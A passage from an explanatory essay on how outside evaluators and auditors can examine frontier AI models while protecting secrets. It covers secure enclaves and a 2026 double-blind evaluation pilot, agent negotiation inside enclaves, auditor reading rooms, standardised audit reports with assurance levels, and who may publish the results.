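6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

Cryptography could in principle do this without special chips. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator would encrypt the questions, the company would run its model on the encrypted questions, and only the evaluator could decrypt the answers. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that its model got a certain score without revealing the weights. But the proposals for such proofs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let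 the company see the whole test. Making advanced cryptography work with the largest models has also been an unsolved research problem.

Enclaves are closer to practical use. In 2024 UK AISI and Anthropic tried them with public stand-ins for their secrets, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The questions came from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computation, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main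 bottleneck.

AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the chip maker and the company running the computer work together against the user. In the pilot, Google ran the computer, owned the model and helped verify the chip's fingerprint. Google also couldn't replace all the proprietary code the model needed, so nobody could check all the software as step 4 requires. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Using another company's cloud would solve part of the problem, if Google were willing to send its model there.

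The pilot used a small model on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues also don't report how the model scored, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe Gemini was.

### Selling an idea from inside a sealed program

The same hardware might help with Arrow's problem by letting someone sell a finding without first giving it away. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the buyer and seller send AI agents into an enclave. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole idea, and the two bargain. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If they don't, it deletes everything, so the buyer learns nothing, whereas a human negotiator would still remember the idea.

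In their model, an idea is worth ω to a buyer who invests in it. The seller can make only αω from it alone, where α is between 0 and 1. Without protection, the threat of expropriation, or use without payment, keeps the seller silent, so the seller earns αω and the buyer gets nothing. Inside the enclave, the buyer can't take the idea without a deal. The agents share the gain from a deal equally, so the price is

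P = αω + ½(ω − αω) = ½(1 + α)ω.

With the figures from the first section, ω is 10 and α is 0.4. A deal creates a gain of 6, so the seller gets 4 + 3 = 7 and the buyer keeps 3.

The hardware may not be secure enough for a very valuable idea, because a more valuable idea makes a break-in more tempting. If the hardware can protect only secrets worth up to 5, the seller reveals a part worth 5 and receives 3.5 for it. The seller can still earn 2 from the rest alone.

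| Protection | Seller gets | Buyer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Enclave that is safe for secrets worth up to 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Enclave that is safe for the whole idea | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret between several enclave providers. They estimate that using five providers, three of which would have to collude to steal the secret, could protect ideas worth up to about $1 billion. They admit that the assumptions behind this figure are somewhat ad hoc.

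The model also assumes that the agents can judge what an idea is worth and that their mistakes don't get worse as ideas become more complex. The buyer can limit overpayment by giving its agent a fixed budget. But judging a new safety method might require training an AI model with it, which could be very expensive inside an enclave.

Proving a few facts about an idea would be simpler than showing it to an agent, but it could mislead the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift, accepts proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much, because just learning that something is possible may help a rival.

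Today's AI agents may be poor at using this protection. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, March 2026) tested ten language models as the seller and scored how much of an invention each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the setting as unprotected and 0.45 when it described a secure enclave. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. Reactions to a passed check varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealing more than twice as much and GPT-4o about 70% less.

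Many agents would therefore lose good deals by saying too little. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is more worrying, because an unverified claim of security led them to reveal more of the secret. The experiment simulated the security checks without using a real enclave, and newer models may do better.

Stephenson and colleagues offer a theory, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to sell an AI safety finding. Even if it worked perfectly, only one buyer would get the finding. The public would benefit more if that buyer were a government or charity that published the finding, much as Williams suggested paying Celera to release its genes.

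### Locked rooms and standard reports

Auditors sometimes need to work directly with a model's weights. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest letting them do so in secure reading rooms like those used in intelligence and nuclear work. Auditors would hand over their phones at the door and have full access inside, but couldn't take files out. A less strict version uses locked-down laptops that connect only to the company's research system and have no USB ports or printers.

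Volkov and colleagues were responding to two leaks. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Meta's LLaMA had leaked a week after Meta announced it. Companies could prevent such leaks by limiting auditors to sending questions to a model, but then they couldn't study its inner workings.

A reading room protects files much better than ideas. Nobody can memorise a large model's billions of weights, but an auditor can easily remember how the company trained it. The company would still want an NDA for its methods but would need one much less for the weights. OpenAI used some of the same precautions in 2026, when METR and Redwood reviewed its monitoring system on devices that never left the building. The rooms would slow auditors down, but Volkov and colleagues didn't know whether they would cut productivity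 by 20% or by a factor of ten.

Brundage and colleagues would keep strict NDAs for the most sensitive material, which only some of the auditors might see, on site. But they would standardise the audit report and require it to cover the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

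The report would also state one of four assurance levels, to tell readers how much confidence the audit justifies. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January 2026. At the second, auditors get more private information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

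Assurance levels would show readers how thoroughly the auditors were able to investigate, whereas METR's redaction statements show only whether important material is missing. The levels would also make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a thorough audit. But other researchers still couldn't test the auditors' reasoning, which was Cotra's complaint about expert verdicts. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from greater demand for audits, though the proposal would also subject auditors to accreditation and outside supervision.

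Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a minimum for what evaluators should publish. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the purpose and method of the test, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators can usually share this without revealing dangerous details. The list also includes a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may not be better.

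### Who may publish the conclusion

Enclaves and reading rooms protect models and data but leave open who may publish the conclusions. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides choose who receives the result, and they could agree to send it only to the company. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a system in which researchers propose questions and the model's owner approves them. An owner with that power can reject questions that might produce embarrassing answers, so it has less need to censor a report. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluations are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

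Technology can help if both sides agree before the test on what will be published. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in enclaves and posting signed results to a public registry, where users could check that the model they are using passed. If the program posted every score automatically, a company couldn't suppress a bad one after seeing it.

The company could still pull out of tests it expected the model to fail, much as companies could leave METR's Frontier Risk Report without anyone knowing, so the registry would also need to list abandoned tests.

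Many important findings aren't scores. For example, no program running a benchmark would have found the gap that METR noticed in Anthropic's staff survey. Evaluators still need a contractual right to publish such findings, but hardware can weaken a company's case for refusing that right. If the weights can't leave the enclave and outsiders never see users' conversations, the company can no longer cite the need to protect either as a reason to require its approval of what an evaluator writes.
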